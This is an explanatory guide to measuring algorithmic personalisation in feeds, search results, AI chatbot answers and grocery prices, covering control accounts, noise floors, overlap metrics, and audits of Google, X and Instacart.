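# How to Measure Algorithmic Personalisation of News, Politics, Commerce and Health Information

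## What personalisation is and why it is hard to measure

Algorithmic personalisation means selecting, ordering or pricing what a person sees using data about that person. Search engines do it when they reorder links for a user, social networks do it when they fill a feed, and a shop does it if it sets a price based on what it knows about the customer. Most personalisation is done by recommender systems, which are programs that pick and rank items such as posts, videos, products or news stories for a user. Researchers and regulators want to know what these systems show to whom, but this is hard to measure because only the company that runs the system can look up every version of a page.

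*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts personalised pages with older media. Anyone could buy the newspaper a neighbour read, and firms such as Nielsen ran representative surveys of who watched what. A personalised page differs from everyone else's by an unknown amount, and its user generally looks at it alone. The University of Amsterdam researchers wanted to study such pages in news, politics, commerce and health, and found that society had no equivalent of the old audience surveys. They lacked a record of exposure, meaning what a system put on a person's screen, as distinct from what the person clicked or believed.

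### How a recommender system fills a page

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes part of the code behind its "For You" feed. A file that accompanies the code describes the steps that produce the feed (X, 2026).

When a user opens the app, the software fetches that user's recent likes, replies and reposts, along with facts such as which accounts the user follows. Auditors use the term signals for anything about a user that the platform can observe or infer. The software then collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a model finds these by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. *A Code-Level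 Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces an earlier, 2025 version of this pipeline, which gathered about 1,700 candidates each time and dropped anything older than 48 hours.

A ranking model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each surviving post, reply to it, share it, or block its author, among other actions. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of the action × probability that this user takes it)

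Likes and replies have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the highest-ranked ones.

Ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. If a like counts as 1, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.13. Post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29. B ranks higher, although the user is five times more likely to like A. For a user with a different history, the probabilities change and the order may reverse.

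### One person's day

A hypothetical user, Ruth, who lives in Ohio, searches for a foreign city that is in the news. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes a demonstration by the writer Eli Pariser during the Egyptian revolution, in which some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got reports of protests and others got travel agencies. Ruth sees only her own results, so she can't tell whether other people got different ones.

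At lunch she opens X. The third post attacks a Senate candidate and comes from an account she does not follow. The system may have chosen it because she argued with a similar post last week, or it may be showing the same post to many people in Ohio.

In the afternoon Ruth puts detergent in an online basket. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, defined personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. The definition at the head of this section is wider, and would include a price that depended on Ruth's postcode without any guess about her willingness to pay. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that shoppers have begun to wonder about such pricing.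 Walmart's chief executive has answered, "We price the product, not the person." Ruth cannot check that, or any other retailer's assurance, from her own basket.

Two nights after a woman watches a clip about insomnia to the end, a video app shows her one that recommends a supplement for poor sleep. Her husband, using the same app beside her on the sofa, gets football clips.

### Four reasons why two screens differ

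The app probably personalised what the couple saw that evening, but two people can see different things for four reasons, and only one of them meets the definition of personalisation.

The system may have used their data. Ruth's viewing history raised the predicted chance that she would watch a clip about sleep, so the system ranked the clip higher.

Two people may see different results because they behaved differently. If Ruth types "Cairo protests" and her husband types "Cairo", they would get different results even from a search engine that knew nothing about either of them. A chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts by time, also differs between users because they follow different accounts.

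The company may have run an A/B test, a routine practice in which companies randomly split users into groups, show each group a different version and compare what they click. In X's 2025 code, the values that control the feed can differ between experiment groups. Bekavac and Mayer also found an optional switch, off by default, that adds random noise to the ranking weights, with new noise for each user each day. With that switch on, two accounts with identical histories could still get different feeds.

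Two people may see different search results because they searched at different times, in different places or on different devices. Search engines update their indexes all the time, and Hannák and colleagues found that two of a company's data centres may return different results for the same query at the same moment.

Some cases are hard to sort this way. Hannák and colleagues searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then straight away for the clothing chain "urban outfitters". Google returned the Boston shop and also results about the chain in Hawaii. It had plainly used data about the searcher, though only from the previous few minutes, and the researchers treated the effect as noise to exclude from their measurements. They also list location as a source of noise, but later in the same paper they report it as one of the few things on which Google and Bing do personalise. An overall figure for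 how much of a service is personalised therefore depends partly on how researchers classified such cases. The standard way to deal with random tests and changing indexes is to run a duplicate account at the same moment and subtract the difference between the two identical accounts (the noise floor) before calling anything personalisation.

### The feedback loop

Ruth's behaviour and the system's use of her data are also hard to separate because each influences the other. Suppose she likes health clips and cooking clips equally, and on Monday the app happens to show her six health clips and four cooking clips. She watches half of each kind, so the log holds three health views and two cooking views. A system that treats the log as a record of her taste will favour health clips on Tuesday, although her taste has not changed and the log also reflects what the app showed her.

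*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes the general feedback loop, in which a company trains its model on data that an earlier recommender has already shaped. In the paper's simulations, the loop made users behave more alike with each cycle, and the users who benefited least from the system were also those whose behaviour converged most. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, modelled an online shop on Amazon purchase data, retraining the recommender periodically. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, but variety across all shoppers fell and demand became concentrated on a few popular products. Both can happen if shoppers branch out into the same products. The results of both papers depend on how the simulated users choose,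 and they show that a feedback loop can have these effects, not that it does on any live platform.

Because of the loop, an outsider cannot see what Ruth's taste was before the recommendations began. A new test account (one that researchers run to imitate a user) lacks her years of history, and an auditor cannot send that history through the system again with one detail changed. Independent researchers generally have only black-box access, which lets them see inputs and outputs but not the code or data. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they therefore have to run real accounts and watch where each one ends up, and that there are more possible histories than anyone could try.

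Platforms also keep changing, so any figure for personalisation needs to include the date it was measured. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to reproduce earlier studies of the video app. The team had to rewrite its code during the project because TikTok changed its features and tried to block automated accounts.

### Three questions that need different studies

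Much confusion about personalisation comes from treating three questions as one: what people are shown, what the system does with a given signal, and how exposure affects people. Each question has its own estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate.

Finding out what people are shown means studying a population, for example to learn how many adults in Ohio saw a clip that recommended the supplement and whether most of them sleep badly. This requires records from real users, and the sample has to resemble the public.

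What the system does with a signal is a matter of cause and effect inside the software, and it needs control rather than representativeness. Morosini and colleagues put it in symbols. Let Y be some feature of a feed, such as its share of political posts. Let s be a signal that the platform can see, such as the age on a profile, and let π be the user's way of behaving: what she likes, whom she follows, what she skips. The effect of displaying the age 55 instead of 25 is the difference in the expected value of Y with π held fixed:

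Δ = E[Y | s = 55, π] − E[Y | s = 25, π]

Comparing a real 55-year-old with a real 25-year-old does not isolate the effect of displayed age, because the two also behave differently. In an invented example, the older user's feed is 30% political and the younger user's is 12%, a gap of 18 points. An account that displays the age 25 but behaves exactly like the older user gets a feed that is 27% political, so displayed age accounts for 3 points of the gap and behaviour for the other 15. A real person is unlikely to match that account's combination of age and behaviour, but researchers can create a test account that does. This is the great advantage of test accounts, although they cannot show how many such people exist.

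Measuring how exposure affects people requires data on their opinions, purchases or health, and preferably a random change in what they see. A study that finds a politically skewed feed has not shown that the feed influenced voters, since large differences in exposure may have small effects. Bodo and colleagues thought that personalised sources probably made up only a small share of most people's news once television, radio and print were counted, and people also ignore or resist what a feed offers them.

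### The families of design

An audit, in this field, is a study that feeds a system chosen inputs, or observes its users, to learn how its outputs depend on them. Bodo and colleagues sorted the available methods into five families:

- Code review: researchers read the program itself, where they can get it.
- Scraping: a script puts queries to a service's public interface and saves the answers.
- Test accounts, or sock puppets: researchers run accounts that imitate users and vary one trait at a time.
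- Observing real users: volunteers let researchers record what their own accounts receive.
- Qualitative study: researchers watch or interview the people who build and run the system, or write such code themselves and reflect on the choices it forces on them.

The Amsterdam group chose to observe real users and built a browser plugin, Robin, to do it. They acknowledged that real users differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to say what caused what, that a representative sample is expensive, and that researchers studying how companies track people end up tracking people too. They also criticised test accounts, because without a comparison against real users, nobody can tell whether a result holds outside the artificial profiles that produced it. The list omits two options that have since become important, randomised experiments on people's feeds and the legal right to request platform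 data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Why reading the code does not settle it

Reviewing a system's code seems to avoid these problems, but few researchers have done it. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, recommends code review for learning what a system's designers intended and which objectives it optimises. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had inspected source code. That study looked at 59 open-source news apps, none of them a large platform's recommender.

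X is the test case because it published its code voluntarily. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that key parameters, model weights and the data were missing from Twitter's first release in 2023. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 release, roughly 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision in the finished timeline back to its source. Thirteen of the trails ended at something X had not published. The ranking model is an external service, as is Grok, the language model that can label posts as spam or "low quality", terms the release does not define. All 30 ranking weights have a published default of 0.0, so the scoring formula as released would give every post the same score. The real values are in a configuration that X has not published.

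The 2023 code multiplied the score of a subscriber with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed that subscriber and by 2 for those who did not. In the 2025 version, those multipliers are either gone or remain only in files that the live feed no longer uses, and a less careful audit could have reported them as current. The feed still passes an author's verification status to the ranking model, but whether this raises a post's score, and by how much, depends on what the model has learned.

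That last problem would remain even if X published everything. Bodo and colleagues had already argued that programmers seldom write discrimination into the code, and that it can emerge when a model learns from data, so reading the code will not reveal it. They added that full disclosure could help people game the system. An outsider also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. In 2026 X released a rewritten system and said that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", leaving the choice of posts largely to a Grok-based model that learns from each user's history. With fewer written rules, the code reveals less about how posts are chosen. The release includes a small trained version that anyone can run, but it may not rank posts as the full one does.

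An auditor can read some facts directly from the code, such as the 48-hour limit in the 2025 version. For most others, the code helps the auditor decide what to test. For example, an auditor who knows that verification enters the ranking model can set up matched accounts that differ only in the checkmark and compare how many people see their posts.

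## Google search results: comparing accounts against a control

Hannák and colleagues set out the duplicate-account method in 2013, using measurements of Google from autumn 2012 and spring 2013 to find which facts about a user change the results. To test gender, for instance, they opened new Google accounts with profiles marked male, female and other, plus a second female account as the control. They counted the male account's results as personalised only if they differed from the first female account's results by more than the control's did.

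The accounts ran the same query at the same moment, so that updates to Google's index would affect all of them. They searched from neighbouring internet addresses, so they appeared to be in the same place, and the researchers sent all the traffic to one Google data centre. One search could affect the results of the next, as with "hawaii" and "urban outfitters", but the effect wore off after about ten minutes, so the accounts waited 11 minutes between queries. Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days, on subjects including politics, news, gadgets and health.

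### The noise floor in numbers

Suppose two identical accounts each get ten links, nine of them the same. The usual measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of links the lists share by the number of distinct links across both lists. Here there are 11 distinct links (nine shared and one unique to each account), so the index is 9/11, or about 0.82.

A third account differs from the first only in its location, and the two share eight links. Together they return 12 different links, so the overlap is 8/12 = 0.67. The identical accounts had an overlap of 0.82, so auditors can attribute only the difference of 0.15 to location. Without that control, an auditor would attribute the whole shortfall of 0.33 from perfect agreement to location. A single pair can mislead by chance, so auditors average over many queries and days. The same subtraction would keep auditors from mistaking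 a shop's random price tests for personalised prices.

The Jaccard index ignores order. Kendall's tau, which Hannák and colleagues used for order, takes every pair of links and checks whether both lists rank them the same way:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten links make 45 pairs. If Google swaps the top two links, 44 pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 43/45 = 0.96. Swapping the ninth and tenth links also gives 0.96, although far fewer people would notice. Searchers concentrate on the top results, which is the reason *You can't see what you can't see* (2019), a study of Google personalisation, gives for using rank-biased overlap instead. That measure compares the two lists' top links, then their top two, their top three and so on, and gives each comparison less weight than the one before:

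RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (share of links in common among the top d)

The researcher picks p, between 0 and 1, to set how fast the weight decreases down the ranking. With p = 0.9, swapping the top two links lowers the score from 1 to 0.90, and swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.995.

### What changed Google's results in 2012 and 2013

Only location and login changed Google's results by more than the noise. Accounts searching from different US states had an average overlap of 0.91. The researchers interpreted this as about one different result per page, though for two full lists of ten it is closer to half a result. Logging in left the links much the same but changed their order. Profile age and gender had no measurable effect, and neither did the browser or a month of searching and clicking like a member of a particular demographic group. One account searched for news 24 times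 a day and clicked on the Fox News result whenever it appeared. After 30 days, Google ranked Fox News about the same for this account as for one that clicked on nothing.

Location matters because many queries have a local answer. A search for the furniture chain "pier one" from California returned a news story about a shop opening nearby, while the same search from Massachusetts returned a map of local branches. Results depend on Google's estimate of the searcher's location, which can be wrong. Nine rented computers in Virginia received British results, apparently because Google had the wrong location on file for their IP addresses. An auditor who lets location vary can easily mistake its effect for that of more personal data. *You can't see what you can't see* cites an earlier comparison in which only 53% of results appeared both in ordinary searches and in searches through Tor and Startpage,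 which hide the user's identity. Tor also hides the user's location, so that figure combines the effect of location with the effects of anything else Google knew about the user.

New accounts have little history, so the team also recruited 200 people with Google accounts through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $2 each. Their browsers ran 80 searches through a relay computer, and two fresh accounts ran each query at the same time. At each position on the page, the researchers counted how often a participant's result differed from a fresh account's, and subtracted how often the two fresh accounts differed from each other. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. For 100 Bing users the figure was 15.8%.

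Most of the Google personalisation came from location. All the searches reached Google from the relay's address, yet participants got results for shop branches in other places, presumably because Google knew from their accounts where they lived. The most personalised queries included "gap", "home depot" and "greece", and "what is gout" was among the least personalised.

The 11.7% is a lower bound, because the relay worked only with an unencrypted version of Google on which some personalisation was switched off. It also comes from 200 American volunteers more than a decade ago. Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, gave test accounts realistic browsing histories and different political leanings, and had them run the same election queries every day. Google gave higher rankings to local news and to sites the account had already visited,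 but did not generally favour sites that matched the account's politics. The higher ranking of visited sites conflicts with the Fox News test. Google may have changed in between, or the later accounts may have had browsing histories detailed enough to affect their results.

### Donated searches in the 2017 German election

Before Germany's federal election of September 2017, volunteers installed a browser plugin that searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians every four hours while the browser was open. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, published the code and the data. The project called this data donation, although the donors passed on new search results rather than records that Google already held about them. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) analysed the results of more than 1,500 donors from the last five weeks of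 the campaign.

Every donor's plugin searched for the same terms at the same times, so differences in results could not come from differences in wording. But the design had no control accounts, so links that two donors did not share could reflect personalisation, region or noise. Krafft and colleagues therefore treated the number of these links as the "scope for personalization", an upper limit on how much personalisation there could be.

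Searches for politicians left little room for personalisation. Two donors who searched for the same politician shared between 7.2 and 8.1 links on average, out of about nine. For parties they shared 4.7 to 7.0, leaving two to four unshared. Many of those were the websites of local party branches. When the researchers removed addresses that named a town, the average number of unshared links fell from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens and to below two for four other parties. It barely changed for the CSU, the Bavarian conservatives, and the researchers suggested this was because few donors were in Bavaria.

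A few lists differed greatly from the rest. Some donors who searched for "CSU" got results about Colorado State University. The researchers could produce very similar lists by changing the language in Google's search settings, so they attributed the unusual lists to that setting. They concluded that Google was not creating isolated filter bubbles, Eli Pariser's term for the separate worlds of information that personalisation might create for people. They acknowledged that the foreign-language lists could be a sign of a filter bubble, but found no drastically different political perspectives in the lists they checked by hand.

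The conclusion holds for searches for the names of politicians and parties, where a party's own site and its Wikipedia page are obvious results. A search for "refugees" leaves Google more room for choice, and the project did not test searches of that kind. The donors were also self-selected, and many presumably came through the project's media partner, Spiegel Online. An early version of the Firefox plugin gave every user the same identifier, and the researchers had to discard about a third of the Google links. The plugin also ran so many searches that interest in some of the less prominent names rose on Google Trends.

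### What people saw and what they clicked

Real people also choose their own search terms and which results to open. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, measured both choices during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Participants answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The researchers also collected the links participants followed from those results and the websites they visited overall. The study, published in *Nature* in 2023, had 275 participants for 2018 and 418 for 2020, according to a Northeastern University news article (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan*).

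Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The preprint reports the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

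The partisan gap in what Google showed people was about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* in 2020. Once the researchers controlled for people's search queries, age and other characteristics, party had no consistent relationship with the partisanship of their results. People's own choices widened the gap. Robertson and colleagues concluded that this pattern suggests an absence of filter bubbles on Google Search and at least some degree of echo chambers, which people build by choosing sources they agree with.

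This design has no control accounts, so it cannot isolate what Google does with a given signal. It still limits what Google could be doing, because if Google were strongly favouring Republican sites for Republicans, the gap in results would be large unless users' search terms happened to cancel it out. The participants had all agreed to install tracking software, and the extension recorded only the first page of results on desktop computers. The study scored whole websites, so two very different articles from the same newspaper received the same score.

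### When every answer is freshly written

All of these studies compare lists of links. Google now often puts an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the links. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found one on 51.5% of a representative set of real queries in December 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity write a whole answer instead of a list of links.

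The text of such an answer changes almost every time, so a word-by-word comparison would find differences even between identical accounts. Auditors have to compare features that can recur, such as the sources an answer cites, the things it recommends and the claims it makes. Each of these has its own noise floor.

Grossman and colleagues measured the noise floor for sources by sending 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment. The links in the ordinary results overlapped by 0.78, and the sources in the AI Overviews by 0.66. Changing the location from New Jersey to Texas lowered the AI Overview figure to 0.64, so location accounts for only 0.02. Changing the device from phone to desktop lowered it to 0.55, a difference of 0.11. Without the identical searches, a researcher would have attributed a difference of 0.36 to location and 0.45 to the device.

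*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions asking for recommendations to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and 50 times from the United States, without logging in. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. The amount of variation differs widely between studies. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one prompt through a system that writes long research reports. Two of those reports typically shared one named entity in eight and almost no citations.

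| Two identical requests | Overlap (1 = same set) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Google links, 2012–13 | 0.998 | Hannák and colleagues |
| Google links | 0.78 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Sources in AI Overviews | 0.66 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Sources cited by Gemini | 0.46 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Items listed by ChatGPT | 0.63 | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
| Items listed by Perplexity | 0.57 | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
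| Entities in research reports | 0.12 | *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Hannák and colleagues sent both searches to one data centre, a step that Grossman and colleagues do not describe. Some of the fall from 0.998 to 0.78 may therefore come from the study design rather than from Google.

In AI search, sources can vary while answers stay much the same, and vice versa. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved different sources but produced similarly worded answers. On ChatGPT, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers using the same search query and citing the same sites still ranked items somewhat differently. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the noise measured in citations also applies to recommendations.

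Claims are the hardest to compare, because someone has to judge whether two statements conflict. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed an AI Overview on the same page as a featured snippet, a passage taken from a website, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Two parents could therefore get conflicting advice without any personalisation, by reading different boxes on the same page.

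A single control account is not enough when answers vary this much. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared search engines by repeating each request many times and calculating

difference = ½ (overlap within A + overlap within B) − overlap between A and B

The formula also works for two accounts. Suppose a fresh account's answers overlap with one another by 0.60 on average, and those of an account with a record that its user is pregnant overlap by 0.70. The average of the two is 0.65, so if answers from one account overlap with answers from the other by 0.50, the difference due to the account is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. An auditor who asked each account only once might get 0.50 or something quite different, and could not tell how much of the gap from full overlap was due to chance.

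The number of repeats needed depends on how close the leading items are. When one item clearly led, eight runs almost always identified it as the engine's most frequent first choice. When two items were nearly tied, eight runs picked the right one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. Noise measurements also go out of date. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which AI Overviews kept only 18% of their pages over two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

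### Chatbots that remember

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did not test logged-in accounts, which give chatbots the most information to personalise with. ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on past conversations, and Gemini can also draw on a user's Google searches. Chatbot personalisation is now also a regulatory question, because the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Bruns's (2026) conference report, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

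Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models through a programming interface, with no memory of any user. When asked to recommend companies, the models without memory named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in the answers real users received. Real users got more varied answers on all nine recommendation questions.

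This is good evidence that repeating a prompt without an account understates how much people's answers differ, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from personal data. The consumer apps may give the model instructions that the programming interface lacks, and those could change the answers for everybody. Hannák and colleagues' method would control for this by having a fresh account ask the same question through the same app at the same moment. Without that control, the study cannot provide an estimate of personalisation comparable to their 11.7%.

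Researchers who control the chatbot can make a cleaner comparison. *ConMem* (2026) compared one reply generated with a stored memory to one generated without it. An automated auditor judged whether the memory had materially changed the reply and labelled any such change useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. With only one reply of each kind, a difference could also arise by chance, although the auditor had to check that the reply had actually used the memory.

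Memory may also change the noise. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that chatbots retrieved irrelevant memories and gave more similar replies to related questions with memory than without it. One user's answers may therefore vary less while differing more from other users' answers, so an auditor has to measure the noise separately for each account.

Repeating the test then becomes a problem, because a chatbot with memory may store the auditor's own questions and so change the account by the twentieth run. The auditor can avoid this by building many accounts with the same history and asking each of them once, but that takes far more work than adding one control account. Even then, the same history may not produce the same memories, because the software selects what to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines what ChatGPT stores about its users and how faithfully, and an auditor would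 need to check every account in the same way before comparing the answers.

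## Instacart prices: shoppers filling the same basket at the same time

A dozen eggs from one shop is the same product for every customer, so prices are simpler to compare than search results. In September 2025, three American organisations checked whether Instacart, a platform for ordering groceries from local shops, showed everyone the same prices. They were Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank; Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation; and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation. They had some reason for suspicion, because Instacart had bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, in 2022, and its website told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

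### The five tests

Four of the tests took place on hour-long video calls, each covering one store: a Safeway in Seattle, another in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. Participants opened an Instacart account if they had none, entered the store's address and chose pickup, so that delivery could not affect the prices. For Target, they gave the store's address as the delivery address. The organisers then helped everyone add the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. At the end of the call, participants sent in screenshots without buying anything and answered a survey about themselves and their use of Instacart.

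Everyone had the same basket and shopped at the same time, so neither differences in taste nor price increases during the day could explain differences in the total. But the participants joined from all over the country, and Instacart might have set prices by each phone's location. For the fifth test, the researchers therefore gathered people in a conference room about a mile from a second Washington Safeway. The results matched those of the video calls. The test produced only 14 usable carts, which is too few to show that location never matters, but enough to show that shoppers in one place could still see several prices.

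The researchers received data from 437 people and could use 193 submissions. Some volunteers would not open an account or could not manage the screenshots. Others selected the wrong box of Cheerios, two packs of pasta instead of one, or a Target in Minneapolis instead of Saint Paul. Losing more than half the sample does little harm to the finding that prices varied, because these mistakes and difficulties probably had nothing to do with the prices shoppers saw. It matters more for determining who paid what, because it removed the people least comfortable with the technology from a group that was mostly Consumer Reports members and did not represent the US population.

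### What the carts showed

Of the items tested, 74% appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen Lucerne eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Differences on single items partly cancelled out across a basket, so totals varied less, by about 7% on average:

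| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The gaps in the last column, calculated from Groundwork Collaborative's published totals, average 6.3%. The published 7% therefore looks like the gap between the most expensive and cheapest baskets, which is larger than the difference between two typical shoppers' totals.

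In Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers also fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If Instacart had drawn a separate price for each shopper and each product, hardly any two carts would have matched, so its software must have been assigning people to ready-made price lists. One shopper with the lowest total still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and baby carrots. A planned experiment would produce this mix of high and low prices, since a retailer has to vary prices in different combinations to learn how each product's price affects sales. A system that guessed each person's willingness to pay for each product could produce the same pattern.

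In a smaller check in November 2025, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers. Prices varied similarly at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

### The $1,200 a year

The most widely repeated figure was an extrapolation. Instacart estimates that each person in a household of four spends $363 a month on groceries. That comes to $363 × 4 × 12 = $17,424 a year for the household, and 7% of that is about $1,200.

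A family would lose that much, compared with one that always saw the cheapest basket, only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart from shops that run price tests all year and saw the most expensive basket every time. Instacart said that the tests were short and that only ten retail partners ran them. A family placed in a random group on each visit would pay the average price. In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average there was about 2% above the cheapest basket, which would cost the family about $340 more a year. The average in Seattle was further above the minimum, because only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total.

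Even $340 is a loss only if everyone would have paid the lowest price without the experiment, and nobody outside the company knows whether they would have. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test gave the other 38% a discount and overcharged nobody. If the normal price was $3.99, 92% of shoppers overpaid. The researchers did not compare these prices with in-store prices or with prices before the test. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price but did not publish that price.

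Others dropped the qualifications when they repeated the number. Groundwork Collaborative's summary had called it a "cost swing" that price differences "could" produce. *(Maryland) H.B. 895*, testimony by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in favour of a state ban, described it as an increase of $1,200 a year for "an average consumer".

### Variation is not personalisation

The study showed that Instacart charged people different prices for the same groceries at the same time, but not that it used data about them to decide who paid more. Pricing is personalised only if it uses such data, and a random price test (a form of A/B test) could produce the same differences without it.

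An auditor can tell the main practices apart by asking what would happen to two identical accounts, and then to accounts whose histories differ:

| What sets the price | Identical accounts, same moment | Accounts with different histories |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, stock or time of day (dynamic pricing) | Same price | Same price |
| Chance (random price test) | May differ | May differ, but neither history costs more on average |
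| Data about the shopper (personalised pricing) | Same price | One history costs more on average |

Companies can combine these practices, so a single price may reflect all of them. People also use the terms loosely in public debate. In *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026) list the Instacart tests as an example of surveillance pricing, the advocates' name for personalised pricing, but note that the company denies it.

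To check whether prices were personalised, the researchers compared average prices between groups of shoppers by age, race, gender, income and frequency of Instacart use, then ran regressions to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from chance. Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data.

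How much weight that null result can bear depends on the size of the sample. For two groups of n shoppers each, with basket prices that have a standard deviation of σ, the smallest gap that a study will reliably find is roughly

gap = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

The factor of 2.8 reflects the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The average test had 39 usable carts, so a trait that divided the shoppers evenly would leave about 20 on each side. With a standard deviation of 3% (the North Canton totals imply about 2.5%), the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is 2.8 × 3% × √(2/20) = 2.7%. If Instacart had charged wealthier shoppers at one store 2% more, the test could easily have missed it.

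Pooling all five tests and allowing for differences between stores would lower the threshold to about 1.2% for traits that split the sample in half. For a minority of 30 among the 193 shoppers, it would be about 1.7%. Analysing single items helps less than you might expect from the larger number of prices. People in the same price group see the same price for each item, so twenty prices from one shopper are far from twenty independent observations.

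The measure of shopping history was also crude. Only in the Target tests did the researchers ask participants whether they had used Instacart never, sometimes or often. Instacart would know what each customer had bought, how often they had used discounts and which shops they had tried. The company said in its marketing that it could use age, household income and purchase history in price experiments, but no outsider has shown that it used this information to set item prices.

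All shoppers at a Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. Instacart's denial is narrower for discounts. It said that food brands using its advertising product "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts and promotions. Anyone repeating the test would therefore need to record the original price, the discount and the final price separately.

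### How to test whether personal data sets the price

Earlier price audits found it hardest to separate what a company knows from what it infers. In 2012, for example, a newspaper investigation showed that Staples' website charged more in low-income neighbourhoods, apparently because those areas had fewer competing shops. Customers' incomes could therefore predict the price without Staples using them. A company can also use a trait but guess it wrongly, in which case the customer's actual trait may not predict the price.

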